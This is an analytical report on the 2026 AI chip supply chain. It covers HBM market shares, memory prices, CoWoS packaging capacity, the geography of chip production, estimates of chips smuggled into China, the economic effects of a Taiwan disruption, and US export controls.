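SK Hynix still had the largest share of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but Samsung was catching up. The shares below are Counterpoint Research's estimates, reported in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. The second-quarter figures add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Company | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
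|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | 21% | 18% |

By the Herfindahl index, the market was as concentrated as one with 2.6 equal firms, compared with 1.7 for pure-play foundries.

Samsung's gain coincided with its early start on HBM4. It began shipping mass-produced HBM4 in February 2026 and sent customers samples of the next version, HBM4E, in May, according to *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). Problems with the timing of HBM4's data signals delayed customers' approval of SK Hynix's version and pushed its full production back to the third quarter, according to TrendForce. Nvidia's changes to Rubin's production schedule also affected demand for HBM4.

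The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion. The estimate is uncertain because Bernstein inferred it from South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages HBM. Samsung's lead also depends on Bernstein's second-quarter estimate for Samsung, which is higher than Counterpoint's. Bernstein put growth from the second quarter at 33% for Samsung and 11% for SK Hynix, but applying those rates to Counterpoint's second-quarter shares would leave SK Hynix about 25% ahead. The bank UBS expects a close race in 2027, with Samsung supplying 41% of HBM by capacity and SK Hynix 39%.

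### Memory prices and contracts

Ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that HBM is no longer clearly the more profitable product. Epoch AI's B200 estimate prices HBM at $15 per gigabyte. If HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, a wafer of ordinary DRAM brings in as much revenue once its price reaches $5 per gigabyte. DDR5 cost roughly $2 to $3 per gigabyte in early 2025, and memory prices have since risen severalfold. TrendForce reports that SK Hynix moved some capacity to server and phone memory while HBM4 was delayed.

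HBM made up 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM revenue at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Bernstein's HBM revenue figure for the third quarter of 2026 is about 14% of the $55.3 billion in DRAM revenue that TrendForce estimates for SK Hynix. Counterpoint found that ordinary DRAM prices rose far more than HBM prices in the second quarter, and that SK Hynix lost market share because it was more focused on HBM (钛媒体's *机构：美光DRAM市场份额紧追SK海力士，位列第三*).

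HBM prices may now be catching up with those of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce forecasts that fourth-quarter contract prices will rise 10% to 15% for ordinary DRAM and 15% to 20% for all DRAM including HBM (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026). The second average would also rise if HBM, which costs more per gigabyte, made up a larger share of shipments. But Counterpoint reported in November that prices for new generations of HBM were still increasing (第一财经, *机构：新一代HBM价格将持续上涨 存储供应商四季度营收有望创新纪录*, 2026).

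Memory manufacturers used to go through booms and busts, expanding during shortages and then having to cut prices. Long-term contracts now cover much of the supply. SK Hynix has agreements with 14 major customers, and its operating margin reached 80% in the third quarter (Hsiao, 2026). According to Epoch AI, some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and EUV machines. TrendForce expects prices to rise more slowly than in the third quarter, partly because long-term contracts cap prices on about half of all DRAM purchases. The contracts give manufacturers more confidence to build fabs but leave less memory for buyers without them.

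Nvidia is looking for another memory supplier. The Information reported in November 2026 that TSMC had begun drawing up plans, at Nvidia's request, to make 3D DRAM, a type of advanced memory. TSMC has not committed to the idea, and a new memory process would probably take years to reach volume production.

### How CoWoS joins the dies

The name CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, follows the order of the work:

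1. TSMC makes interposers, thin layers of silicon that carry wiring but usually no transistors, on a separate wafer.
2. Machines place tested processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer and solder them to it through tiny bumps, about 40 micrometres apart.
3. Resin fills the gaps and holds the parts in place. TSMC then grinds the back of the wafer to expose its vertical connections and adds larger bumps.
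4. A saw cuts the wafer into separate modules.
5. Each module goes onto a substrate, a small laminated board whose wiring spreads out the connections so that the chip can fit on an ordinary circuit board.

The simpler form, CoWoS-S, uses a single piece of silicon, called an interposer, under all the dies. Large silicon interposers are hard to make and can crack, so Blackwell chips use CoWoS-L, which puts small silicon bridges only where dies need dense connections. Resin and copper wiring make up the rest of the layer.

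Ordinary packaging mounts dies directly on a substrate, whose wiring is too coarse for HBM. An HBM4 stack is about 11 mm wide and has 2,048 data wires, so running them all towards the processor in one layer would leave 5.4 micrometres for each. On a typical substrate, a wire and the gap beside it take up about 20 micrometres, so the data wires alone would need four layers, and power and control signals would need more. Silicon wiring can be less than a micrometre wide. The eight stacks in a Rubin GPU have 16,384 data wires in total, while a high-end graphics card with conventional memory has about 512.

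### How much CoWoS capacity there is

TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. The figures up to 2025 are analysts' estimates collected by Epoch AI. The figures for 2026 and 2028 come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC’s CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which summarises an article by Taiwan's TechNews. The figure for 2027 comes from *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026).

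| Date | Wafers per month | Status |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | estimate |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | estimate |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | estimate |
| End of 2026 | about 130,000 | expected |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | market rumour |
| 2028 | 260,000 | reported plan |

Epoch AI's dataset uses an older forecast of 90,000 to 110,000 for the end of 2026, so expectations have risen by about 30%.

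The number of chips TSMC can package has grown more slowly than the number of wafers it can process, because packages have become larger. An H100 has one die of 814 mm² and room for six memory stacks. A B200 has two dies of about that size and eight stacks. If gaps and margins add a tenth to these areas and the packages are square, about 30 H100s fit on a CoWoS wafer but only 17 B200s. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, capacity grew 4.8-fold in wafers but only 2.7-fold in packages, from enough for about 435,000 H100s a month to enough for 1.2 million B200s.

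Better packaging yields have reduced the cost of failures. *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) puts the share of working packages above 98%. At that yield, failures add about $80 to the cost of a B200, compared with $950 at the 80% yield assumed earlier. TSMC can gain almost no further output by fixing failures, so it has to install more equipment to produce more.

That equipment takes about eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. TSMC has not confirmed the price increase. A 20% increase would add about $200 to the cost of packaging a B200, or 0.6% of the chip's selling price, so it would do little to reduce demand.

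### Outside packagers, Intel's EMIB and panels

In July, TSMC's chairman called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight", while the company's partners in outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) were expanding (*TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*, Wang, 2026). OSAT companies include ASE and Amkor. The easiest step to outsource is the last one, attaching finished modules to substrates. Joining dies to the interposer needs more precision, and mistakes cost more.

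AsiaAI.FYI names Amkor and the Taiwanese foundry UMC among the companies receiving overflow work. According to *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* (Chen, 2026), outside packagers have also been raising prices, so sending them work relieves TSMC but doesn't necessarily make packaging cheap or plentiful.

Intel offers a competing method called EMIB, or embedded multi-die interconnect bridge. It embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate, under the edges where two dies meet, so it does not need an interposer beneath the entire package. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, which help deliver power to HBM4. Intel is offering it for custom AI chips, with Google and Amazon as potential customers. A designer could have TSMC make the processor dies and Intel package them, which would relieve the CoWoS shortage but not the shortages of wafers or memory.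 But designers have to lay out a chip for a particular packaging method, so they cannot quickly move an existing product to EMIB.

Manufacturers could also increase output by replacing round wafers with rectangular panels. Square packages leave unused space around the edge of a round wafer, and larger packages waste more. Under the same assumptions as before, a wafer fits 17 B200-sized packages, which cover 68% of its area. A panel of 515 by 510 mm would fit 81, covering 87%. TSMC is developing a panel version of CoWoS called CoPoS, starting with panels of 310 by 310 mm. These would hold 25 packages each, a smaller gain. Large panels bend when heated, and most existing equipment handles only wafers. According to reports in 2025, mass production would begin around 2028 or 2029, so panels will probably contribute little before then.

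### From packaging to memory to wafers

The tightest part of the supply chain changed, according to Epoch AI's data on chip components. The table gives the combined share of supply that went to Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

| Period | CoWoS capacity | HBM, by value |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |
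| All of 2025 | about 87% | about 90% |

At the end of 2024 the four designers were using nearly every CoWoS wafer TSMC could process. TSMC then expanded faster than their needs grew, which freed some capacity. Their demand for memory rose sharply as they moved to chips such as the B300. US export controls also cut off most Chinese buyers, which left more HBM for American designers and raised their share. Nvidia's share alone rose from 46% of the HBM market in 2024 to 69% in 2025.

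The two columns measure supply differently. For CoWoS, Epoch AI estimates how much TSMC could have packaged, so idle equipment lowers the designers' share. For HBM, it uses the value of memory makers' sales, so the designers' share could be 97% even if factories had spare capacity. SK Hynix and Micron had sold out for the year, which is stronger evidence of a memory shortage. The fourth-quarter share is also sensitive to assumptions about how much memory Nvidia held in stock. The annual figures are more reliable, and Epoch AI finds that they agree with several outside estimates.

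Epoch AI has also published a higher CoWoS share for 2025, over 90%. Most of the difference comes from the period used to measure supply. The higher share comes from an earlier estimate, which measures supply over a year that starts eight weeks sooner because chips are packaged about eight weeks before they ship. TSMC was expanding quickly, so that period contains fewer wafers, about 580,000 to 625,000. The later dataset uses calendar quarters for both supply and demand. It lists 377,000 wafers for Nvidia, or 58.5% of the total, which implies a supply of about 644,000. The designers' 87% of that is 560,000 wafers, which would be 93% of a supply of 600,000. Epoch AI's other figure, 80% to 85%, is for the period after the first quarter of 2025, when capacity was less tight.

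Leading-edge logic was a softer limit than HBM, even though TSMC's fabs were busy, because AI chip designers could compete for wafers used in phones, PCs and network equipment. Epoch AI's publications put the four designers' share of these wafers in 2025 between 10% and 12%. To double a 10% share, they would have needed to outbid other customers for one in nine of the wafers those customers were using. Doubling their HBM at the end of 2025 would have required new production lines.

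The low share understates the competition for wafers as AI chips move to 3nm. In 2025 the four designers used about 380,000 wafers, mostly from the 5nm family. The same number of 3nm wafers would have been 27% of that year's 3nm supply, which Apple and other phone-chip designers also need. TSMC's 3nm output had reached up to 175,000 wafers a month by June 2026 and still fell short of AI demand, according to *TSMC’s 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026). TSMC's packaging plans would increase demand further. Filling 260,000 CoWoS wafers a month with chips of Rubin's size would take about 230,000 logic wafers a month, assuming 17 packages per CoWoS wafer and 38 working dies per logic wafer.

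### Higher prices for phones and PCs

Phones and PCs use different memory chips from AI accelerators, but the same manufacturers make both, often in the same fabs. A wafer used for HBM yields only about a third as many gigabytes as one used for ordinary DRAM. AI servers also need large amounts of ordinary DRAM. TrendForce attributes the price rise in the third quarter mainly to American cloud companies, which ordered more server memory even after signing long-term contracts. Catching up on HBM production would therefore not be enough to end the shortage.

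Supply agreements and committed AI orders now take about half of the available DRAM and flash storage capacity, according to IDC. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) gives IDC's December forecasts. The 2026 phone figure below is calculated from IDC's forecast of a 14% fall.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
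| Phones under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | about $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

Shipments of phones costing less than $200 fall by 353 million over the two years, while the whole market falls by 314 million. Shipments of more expensive phones therefore rise slightly, partly because price increases push some cheap models above $200. Memory makes up a larger share of the cost of a cheap phone, and its buyers are less able to pay more. IDC expects iPhone shipments to fall only 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones. Revenue from phones should still grow by 1.9%.

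IDC now expects a smaller fall in smartphone shipments in 2026 than it did in August, in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026). But it has cut its forecast for 2027 by 72 million phones, so it now expects the slump to last longer. The cheapest PCs are also disappearing from the market, and IDC doesn't expect sales to rebound even if AI demand cools, according to *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026). IDC expects memory supply to improve only in the second half of 2028, because new capacity will go to AI and servers first. Some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

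### The limit at the end of 2026

By late 2026, memory, packaging and advanced wafers were all scarce. In September, TSMC was short of 3nm, 2nm and CoWoS capacity, and Nvidia and Apple were taking most of what it had, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). Amazon had obtained more 3nm capacity for its own chips. In early December, Broadcom, which orders Google's TPUs, needed more wafers from TSMC and was also short of packaging, optical components and circuit boards (EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*).

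One rough way to compare the three main components is to estimate how many chips with two large dies and 288 gigabytes of memory could be made from a month's supply of each. The HBM estimate uses Bernstein's third-quarter revenue figures for Samsung and SK Hynix, an assumed 18% market share for Micron, and the older price of $15 per gigabyte.

| Component | Monthly supply | Chips per month |
|---|---|---|
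| HBM | 440 million gigabytes | 1.5 million |
| CoWoS | 130,000 wafers | 2.2 million |
| 3nm logic | 175,000 wafers | 3.3 million |

HBM is the tightest constraint by this measure, and a higher price per gigabyte would lower its figure, since the same revenue would represent less memory. But AI designers cannot have all the 3nm wafers, and half of them would be enough for 1.7 million chips, close to the limit set by memory. The CoWoS figure uses capacity expected at the end of the year, so capacity in the third quarter was lower.

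Prices also suggest that memory is the tightest constraint, since it has become several times more expensive, while TSMC is reportedly considering raising CoWoS prices by at most 20%. But price is an imperfect guide, because TSMC allocates scarce capacity among long-standing customers and charges less than they might pay. The tightest constraint also varies by company. Nvidia is worried enough about memory to ask TSMC to make it, whereas Broadcom's most pressing need appears to be wafers. Because supplies of memory, packaging and wafers are all close to their limits, expanding just one would raise the output of AI chips only a little before another ran short.

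## Which countries make AI chips and which receive them

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, and about 72% of the computing power in those chips ends up in the US. TSMC makes the processor dies for most AI chips in Taiwan and joins the dies to the memory there.

### National shares of each production step

A country's share of production can mean the share made within its borders or the share made by its companies. Micron, for example, is American but makes most of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. The shares below are based on factory location where possible, because an earthquake or a blockade can stop a factory no matter who owns it.

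Estimates vary most for leading-edge logic chips. Bloomberg Economics (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic capacity at 62%, based on 2024 data. ITIF (2025), an American think tank, puts its share of the most complex logic chips at 92%. The estimates probably differ because they use different dates and definitions. A broad definition includes many phone and PC processors that Samsung and Intel make outside Taiwan. The higher figure is closer to Taiwan's share of AI chips, most of which come from TSMC.

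Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even with China's smaller designers included, American companies probably design more than 90% of AI chips, measured by computing power.

Trade data give the best indication of where companies assemble servers. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* tracks three customs categories that cover servers, GPUs and their parts. Taiwan supplied 49% of US imports in these categories in the second quarter of 2025. Mexico supplied about a third as much as Taiwan, and Vietnam about a fifth as much.

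China matters more for raw materials. According to Ruberry (2026, *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*), it has about 90% of the rare earths needed for chipmaking, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy comes from China.

| Step | Approximate shares | Date | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | US over 90% | 2026 | inferred from Epoch AI's Huawei estimate |
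| Leading-edge logic | Taiwan 62–92%, South Korea and the US most of the rest | 2022–2024 | Bloomberg Economics, ITIF |
| HBM | South Korea 82%, Taiwan and Japan most of the rest | second quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint's company shares |
| CoWoS packaging | Taiwan nearly 100% | 2026 | location of TSMC's packaging plants |
| EUV lithography | Netherlands 100% | 2026 | ASML's monopoly |
| Other equipment and materials | mainly the US, Japan and the Netherlands; China 90% of rare earths | 2026 | Ruberry for China |
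| Server assembly | Taiwan 49% of US imports | second quarter of 2025 | calculated from Federal Reserve data |

No country controls its own step completely. ASML, for example, depends on German mirrors and an American light source.

### TSMC's factories outside Taiwan

TSMC is building leading-edge fabs in Arizona and Japan. Its German fab will make older types of chip for cars and industry.

| Fab | Node | Volume production | Scale or status |
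|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4nm | since late 2024 | over 100 million chips for Apple in 2026 |
| Arizona 2 | 3nm | third quarter of 2027 | building finished, equipment going in |
| Arizona 3 | 2nm and A16 | by 2030 | equipment due from September 2027 |
| Kumamoto 1, Japan | 12–28nm | since late 2024 | 55,000 wafers a month planned |
| Kumamoto 2, Japan | probably 3nm | no date announced | under construction |
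| Dresden, Germany | 12–28nm | end of 2027, by the original plan | 40,000 wafers a month planned |

Apple's figure, reported in GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), allows a rough estimate of Arizona's output. If the average die measures 100 mm² and 90% of dies work, a wafer yields about 576 chips. Apple's order would then take about 14,500 wafers a month, compared with the 175,000 that TSMC makes at 3nm. Many of Apple's chips are smaller than 100 mm² and would need fewer wafers, but the fab also serves other customers, including Nvidia.

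TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly five years to go from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two in Taiwan, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona*, which attributes the delay to labour problems, rising costs and cultural differences. The five years probably count from TSMC's announcement in 2020, because construction began in 2021. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* reports that yields are now comparable to those in Taiwan, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the fab contributes to profits.

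TSMC has changed the schedule for its second Arizona fab several times. In 2022 it promised 3nm production there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022), but it later postponed this to 2028. In January 2026 it moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). In October it settled on the third quarter of 2027, 张 reports.

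Plans for later fabs are much less definite. TSMC's commitment in Arizona has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. President Trump put the total at $365 billion at a ceremony for the fifth fab on 4 December, but TSMC told Reuters that it had not changed. The money is meant to pay for 12 facilities. The City of Phoenix describes the four newest as fabs for 2nm or better, but TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, confirmed to an analyst that the number includes packaging plants. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei also said that the schedule would depend on the market.

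Once TSMC completes all the fabs it has announced, about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2nm and below should be in Arizona. But the company is expanding faster at home, with 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs planned in Taiwan over the next several years, compared with five or six abroad. It is also converting 5nm equipment in Taiwan to 3nm. An industry forecast cited by Campanella and Haigh (2025) puts the US share of world capacity below 10nm at almost 30% by 2032. That share includes Intel's and Samsung's American fabs and older nodes, so it does not mean 30% of AI chips will come from the US.

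### Subsidies, tariffs and the cost of moving

Governments have paid for part of this expansion. The US awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, Germany approved about €5 billion for Dresden, and Japan promised up to ¥1.2 trillion for the two Kumamoto fabs. The American grant covers only 2.5% of the $265 billion. A federal tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025, is worth far more and could come to $7 billion on a $20 billion fab. As Congress wrote it, the credit covers only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026.

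Trade policy also pushes Taiwanese companies to make chips in the US. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) presents the latest increase in TSMC's US investment as a result of the US–Taiwan trade deal of January 2026, which includes $250 billion of direct investment by Taiwanese companies. Under the terms published in January, a Taiwanese company building US capacity can import up to 2.5 times that capacity without paying chip tariffs. TSMC attributes the investment to demand from American customers, which is also plausible given the shortage of advanced wafers.

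TSMC does not publish the cost of an Arizona wafer. It forecasts that its overseas fabs will lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and 3 to 4 points later. At this year's expected revenue of $176 billion, 2.5 points is $4.4 billion. Suppose the margin would otherwise be 70%, so that a dollar of sales costs TSMC 30 cents to produce. The cost abroad then depends on how much of its revenue the overseas fabs bring in:

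cost abroad per dollar of sales = 0.30 + 0.025 ÷ overseas share of revenue

If the share is 10%, the cost is 55 cents, or 83% more than in Taiwan. If it is 20%, the cost is 42.5 cents, or 42% more. Some of the difference should disappear as new fabs fill up. But TSMC adjusts its prices according to where it makes the wafers, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*. If it charges more for Arizona wafers, its margin understates the additional cost.

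Even a large difference in the cost of making processor dies hardly matters to buyers of AI chips. Doubling that cost for a B200 would add less than 3% to its price.

### Arizona dies still need packaging in Asia

AI processor dies made in Arizona can't yet be packaged into finished chips there. TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026, and Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reports that two plants should open by 2028. Until then, nearly all Arizona dies that need CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging method, have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Simpler chips, such as phone processors, have more packaging options.

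Other companies are also building in the US. Amkor plans to start packaging chips in Arizona in 2028, and SK Hynix plans to package HBM in Indiana the same year. Intel already does advanced packaging in New Mexico, but designers would have to adapt their chips to Intel's method. TSMC is still adding capacity in Taiwan. Its plants are turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the world's largest packaging bases, according to *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026).

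### Where finished chips go

Customs records show which goods cross a border, but not which country finally uses them. For that, analysts need a calculation along these lines:

chips that stay in a country = imports − exports + domestic production

Import figures can be misleading if exports are ignored. In 2023 Hong Kong imported $66.9 billion of processors and related computer equipment, more than three times as much as the US, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*. Hong Kong re-exported much of this to mainland China and other markets. An AI chip can also cross several borders. If it goes from Taiwan to Mexico as a component and then to the US inside a server, adding up every country's imports counts it twice.

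Epoch AI uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries.

Such estimates are difficult because customs categories do not separate AI chips from other computer hardware, and officials in different countries classify the same goods differently. The table compares American and Taiwanese records of the same trade in the second quarter of 2025, using figures calculated from the Federal Reserve's monthly data.

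| Customs category | US imports from Taiwan | Taiwan's exports to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Processing units, including servers | $14.7 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Other units, such as graphics cards | $4.5 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Parts and accessories | $10.6 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Total | $29.8 billion | $29.7 billion |

The totals almost match, but Taiwan recorded more than three times as much trade in the second category. Estimates based only on that category would vary widely depending on which country's records were used, so estimates should combine all three categories.

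The dollar value of imports also doesn't measure their computing power. In July 2025 the US accounted for 49% of the world's imports in these categories, and China and Hong Kong for 19%. The gap is wider in Epoch AI's figures, probably because Epoch AI tries to exclude ordinary computers and goods in transit, and because American buyers can get chips with more computing power per dollar.

Smuggled chips are the hardest to trace. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though differences in classification or timing could explain some of it.

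Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's total and a third of China's. This implies that China had about 2 million of the world's 22 million H100-equivalents, or 9%. If smugglers brought in 1.6 million, China's share would be about 13%. Smuggling therefore adds substantially to China's capacity but does not bring it close to that of the US.

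Counts of known data centres give similar results for the US. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the US has about 75% of the computing power in its dataset and China 15%. The Federal Reserve's analysis uses later data, up to July 2025, and gives 69% and 18%. These datasets cover only 10% to 20% of world capacity, and the figures for China are minimums. IFP also puts the US share at roughly 75%. The US share is therefore fairly certain, but China's could be from just under 10% to nearly 20%. Companies can rent computing power in other countries, so none of these figures shows who uses the chips.

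### How a disruption in Taiwan would reach AI

If chip production halted, existing data centres would keep running but would stop growing. The world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, a year without deliveries would leave the world with about 38% of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

Existing inventory would delay the effect only briefly. TSMC held 87 days of inventory in mid-2026, partly because it was starting 2nm production. But much of a foundry's inventory is unfinished wafers inside its fabs, and a disaster or blockade would trap or destroy these too. If TSMC lost every unfinished wafer but its machines were undamaged, it would still need about three months to complete new ones, and the accelerators would ship roughly ten weeks after that.

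Earthquakes have so far done limited damage. One in January 2025 cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion, or 0.6% of that quarter's revenue. A stronger earthquake near its main sites could do much more harm, because the machines must position wafers to within a few nanometres and need careful realignment after a shock. A short power failure can ruin wafers being processed but usually leaves the machines intact. A longer one is a greater danger. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel, and in recent years it has stored only about eleven days' supply of the natural gas that generates almost half its electricity. A blockade could therefore stop the fabs without any attack on them, by cutting off fuel and materials.

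Factories elsewhere could replace only part of the lost output. The four big designers used about 380,000 leading-edge wafers in 2025, or 32,000 a month. TSMC's Arizona fab could supply almost half of that monthly total if it gave AI chips all of the 14,500 wafers a month estimated above for Apple. But the fab can't make 3nm chips such as Rubin, and CoWoS packaging would be missing. Moving a chip to Samsung or Intel would require a new physical design, which can take a year or more, followed by months of manufacturing.

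Rebuilding Taiwan's capacity would take much longer. New fabs take two to three years to build even under good conditions, and matching just TSMC's 3nm output could require all the EUV machines ASML makes in a year. There is also little spare capacity, since chip production already limits how fast companies can expand, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026).

### What economic models estimate

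Bloomberg Economics models a one-year blockade of Taiwan and a one-year war between the US and China over the island. Its estimates combine losses from missing chips, reduced trade and falling financial markets. The table shows the first-year effects.

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| World GDP | −5.3% | −9.6% |
| US GDP | −3.2% | −6.6% |
| China's GDP | −8.9% | −11% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −12.5% | −40% (assumed) |
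| Output of advanced electronics | −60% | −75% outside China |
| Output of other industries that use chips | −30% | −65% outside China |

Bloomberg Economics considers both scenarios unlikely for now. It expects tensions to rise without a major crisis, an outcome that would cost the world economy only 0.2%.

The results depend heavily on the assumption that output falls as much as the supply of chips. A missing chip can stop a whole production line, as happened to carmakers during the pandemic, but manufacturers can reduce the loss by redesigning products or reserving scarce chips for their most valuable ones. Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that its estimates could also be too low. A war would cost more than 15% of world GDP if every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, and a crash in AI shares could be worse than modelled.

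Industries that directly use chips produce 5.3% of world output. If a blockade cut their output by 30% to 60%, the direct loss would be 1.6% to 3.2% of world GDP. At least two percentage points of the estimated total loss of 5.3% must come from knock-on effects in other industries, trade and finance, which are harder to model than the shortage itself.

A 2023 working paper for the US International Trade Commission, cited by ITIF, estimates that a major disruption in Taiwan would raise the price of logic chips in the US by 59%. The increase for AI chips would probably be larger, because this average includes simpler chips that have other suppliers. Nvidia's customers could easily afford to pay 59% more for the dies, but they could not buy new ones if production stopped.

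### Why China's economy is more exposed

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US. It used input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others, to trace chips through both economies. It then modelled a disruption in Taiwan and a separation of the American and Chinese economies.

Suppose a $100 machine contains $3 of chips bought directly and $10 of electronics, and chips make up 20% of the cost of those electronics. The machine then depends on $5 of chips in total. For a whole economy, with A as the table of inputs per dollar of output and I as the identity matrix, the total inputs needed for final demand d are:

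total output required = (I − A)⁻¹ × d

This calculation follows purchases through every stage of production. It normally assumes that each industry uses inputs in fixed proportions, so it allows for little substitution between inputs. It also measures chips by their cost, which can understate the importance of a cheap chip that a product cannot work without.

China's greater exposure makes sense because manufacturing, especially of electronics, is a much larger part of its economy. Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario gives almost the same ratio, with China's GDP loss 2.8 times as large as that of the US. The ratio is only 1.7 in its war scenario, where China stops exporting the older types of chip it makes, which protects Chinese factories and worsens shortages elsewhere.

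The 2.7 figure describes whole economies. Although a blockade could damage China's economy more, it would probably slow the growth of AI more in the US. The US has most of the world's AI computing power and gets nearly all its new AI chips through Taiwan, while China makes some of its own. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that American leadership in AI depends on Taiwan's suppliers.

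## Export controls and China's separate supply chain

US export controls restrict which AI chips China can import, which memory and machines it can use to make its own and, since November 2026, how much computing power Chinese companies can rent abroad. Analysts disagree about whether the controls hold China back or push it to build a rival industry sooner.

### Controls on machines, chips and memory

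The earliest measures targeted particular companies and machines. In 2019 the US put Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips, on its Entity List, so suppliers needed a licence to sell it American technology. In 2020 the US extended the restriction to chips that foreign foundries made for Huawei with American equipment, which cut the company off from TSMC. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the US restricted equipment for Chinese fabs making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, and the Dutch controls covered ASML's best DUV machines.

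The October 2022 rules also contained the first general controls on AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the rules. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. BIS banned those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then sold China the much slower H20.

In December 2024 BIS extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory stacks that deliver more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Each stack in a B200 delivers about four times that. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude that China can generally still import memory built to the old HBM2 standard, but not HBM2E or anything newer.

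Policy on finished chips has changed several times since then. In April 2025 the US began to require licences for the H20. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal to about 220,000 H100s. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports. In December 2025 the US agreed to let Nvidia sell the far more powerful H200 to approved customers in return for a 25% fee. Tom's Hardware reports that American regulators require Chinese buyers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. A buyer cannot satisfy both governments, and Nvidia assumes no data-centre chip revenue from China in its financial forecasts.

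### How the performance thresholds work

The main measure in the chip rules is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip supports several precisions, the highest result counts. Multiplying by the number of bits stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter numbers. An H100, for example, scores about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits.

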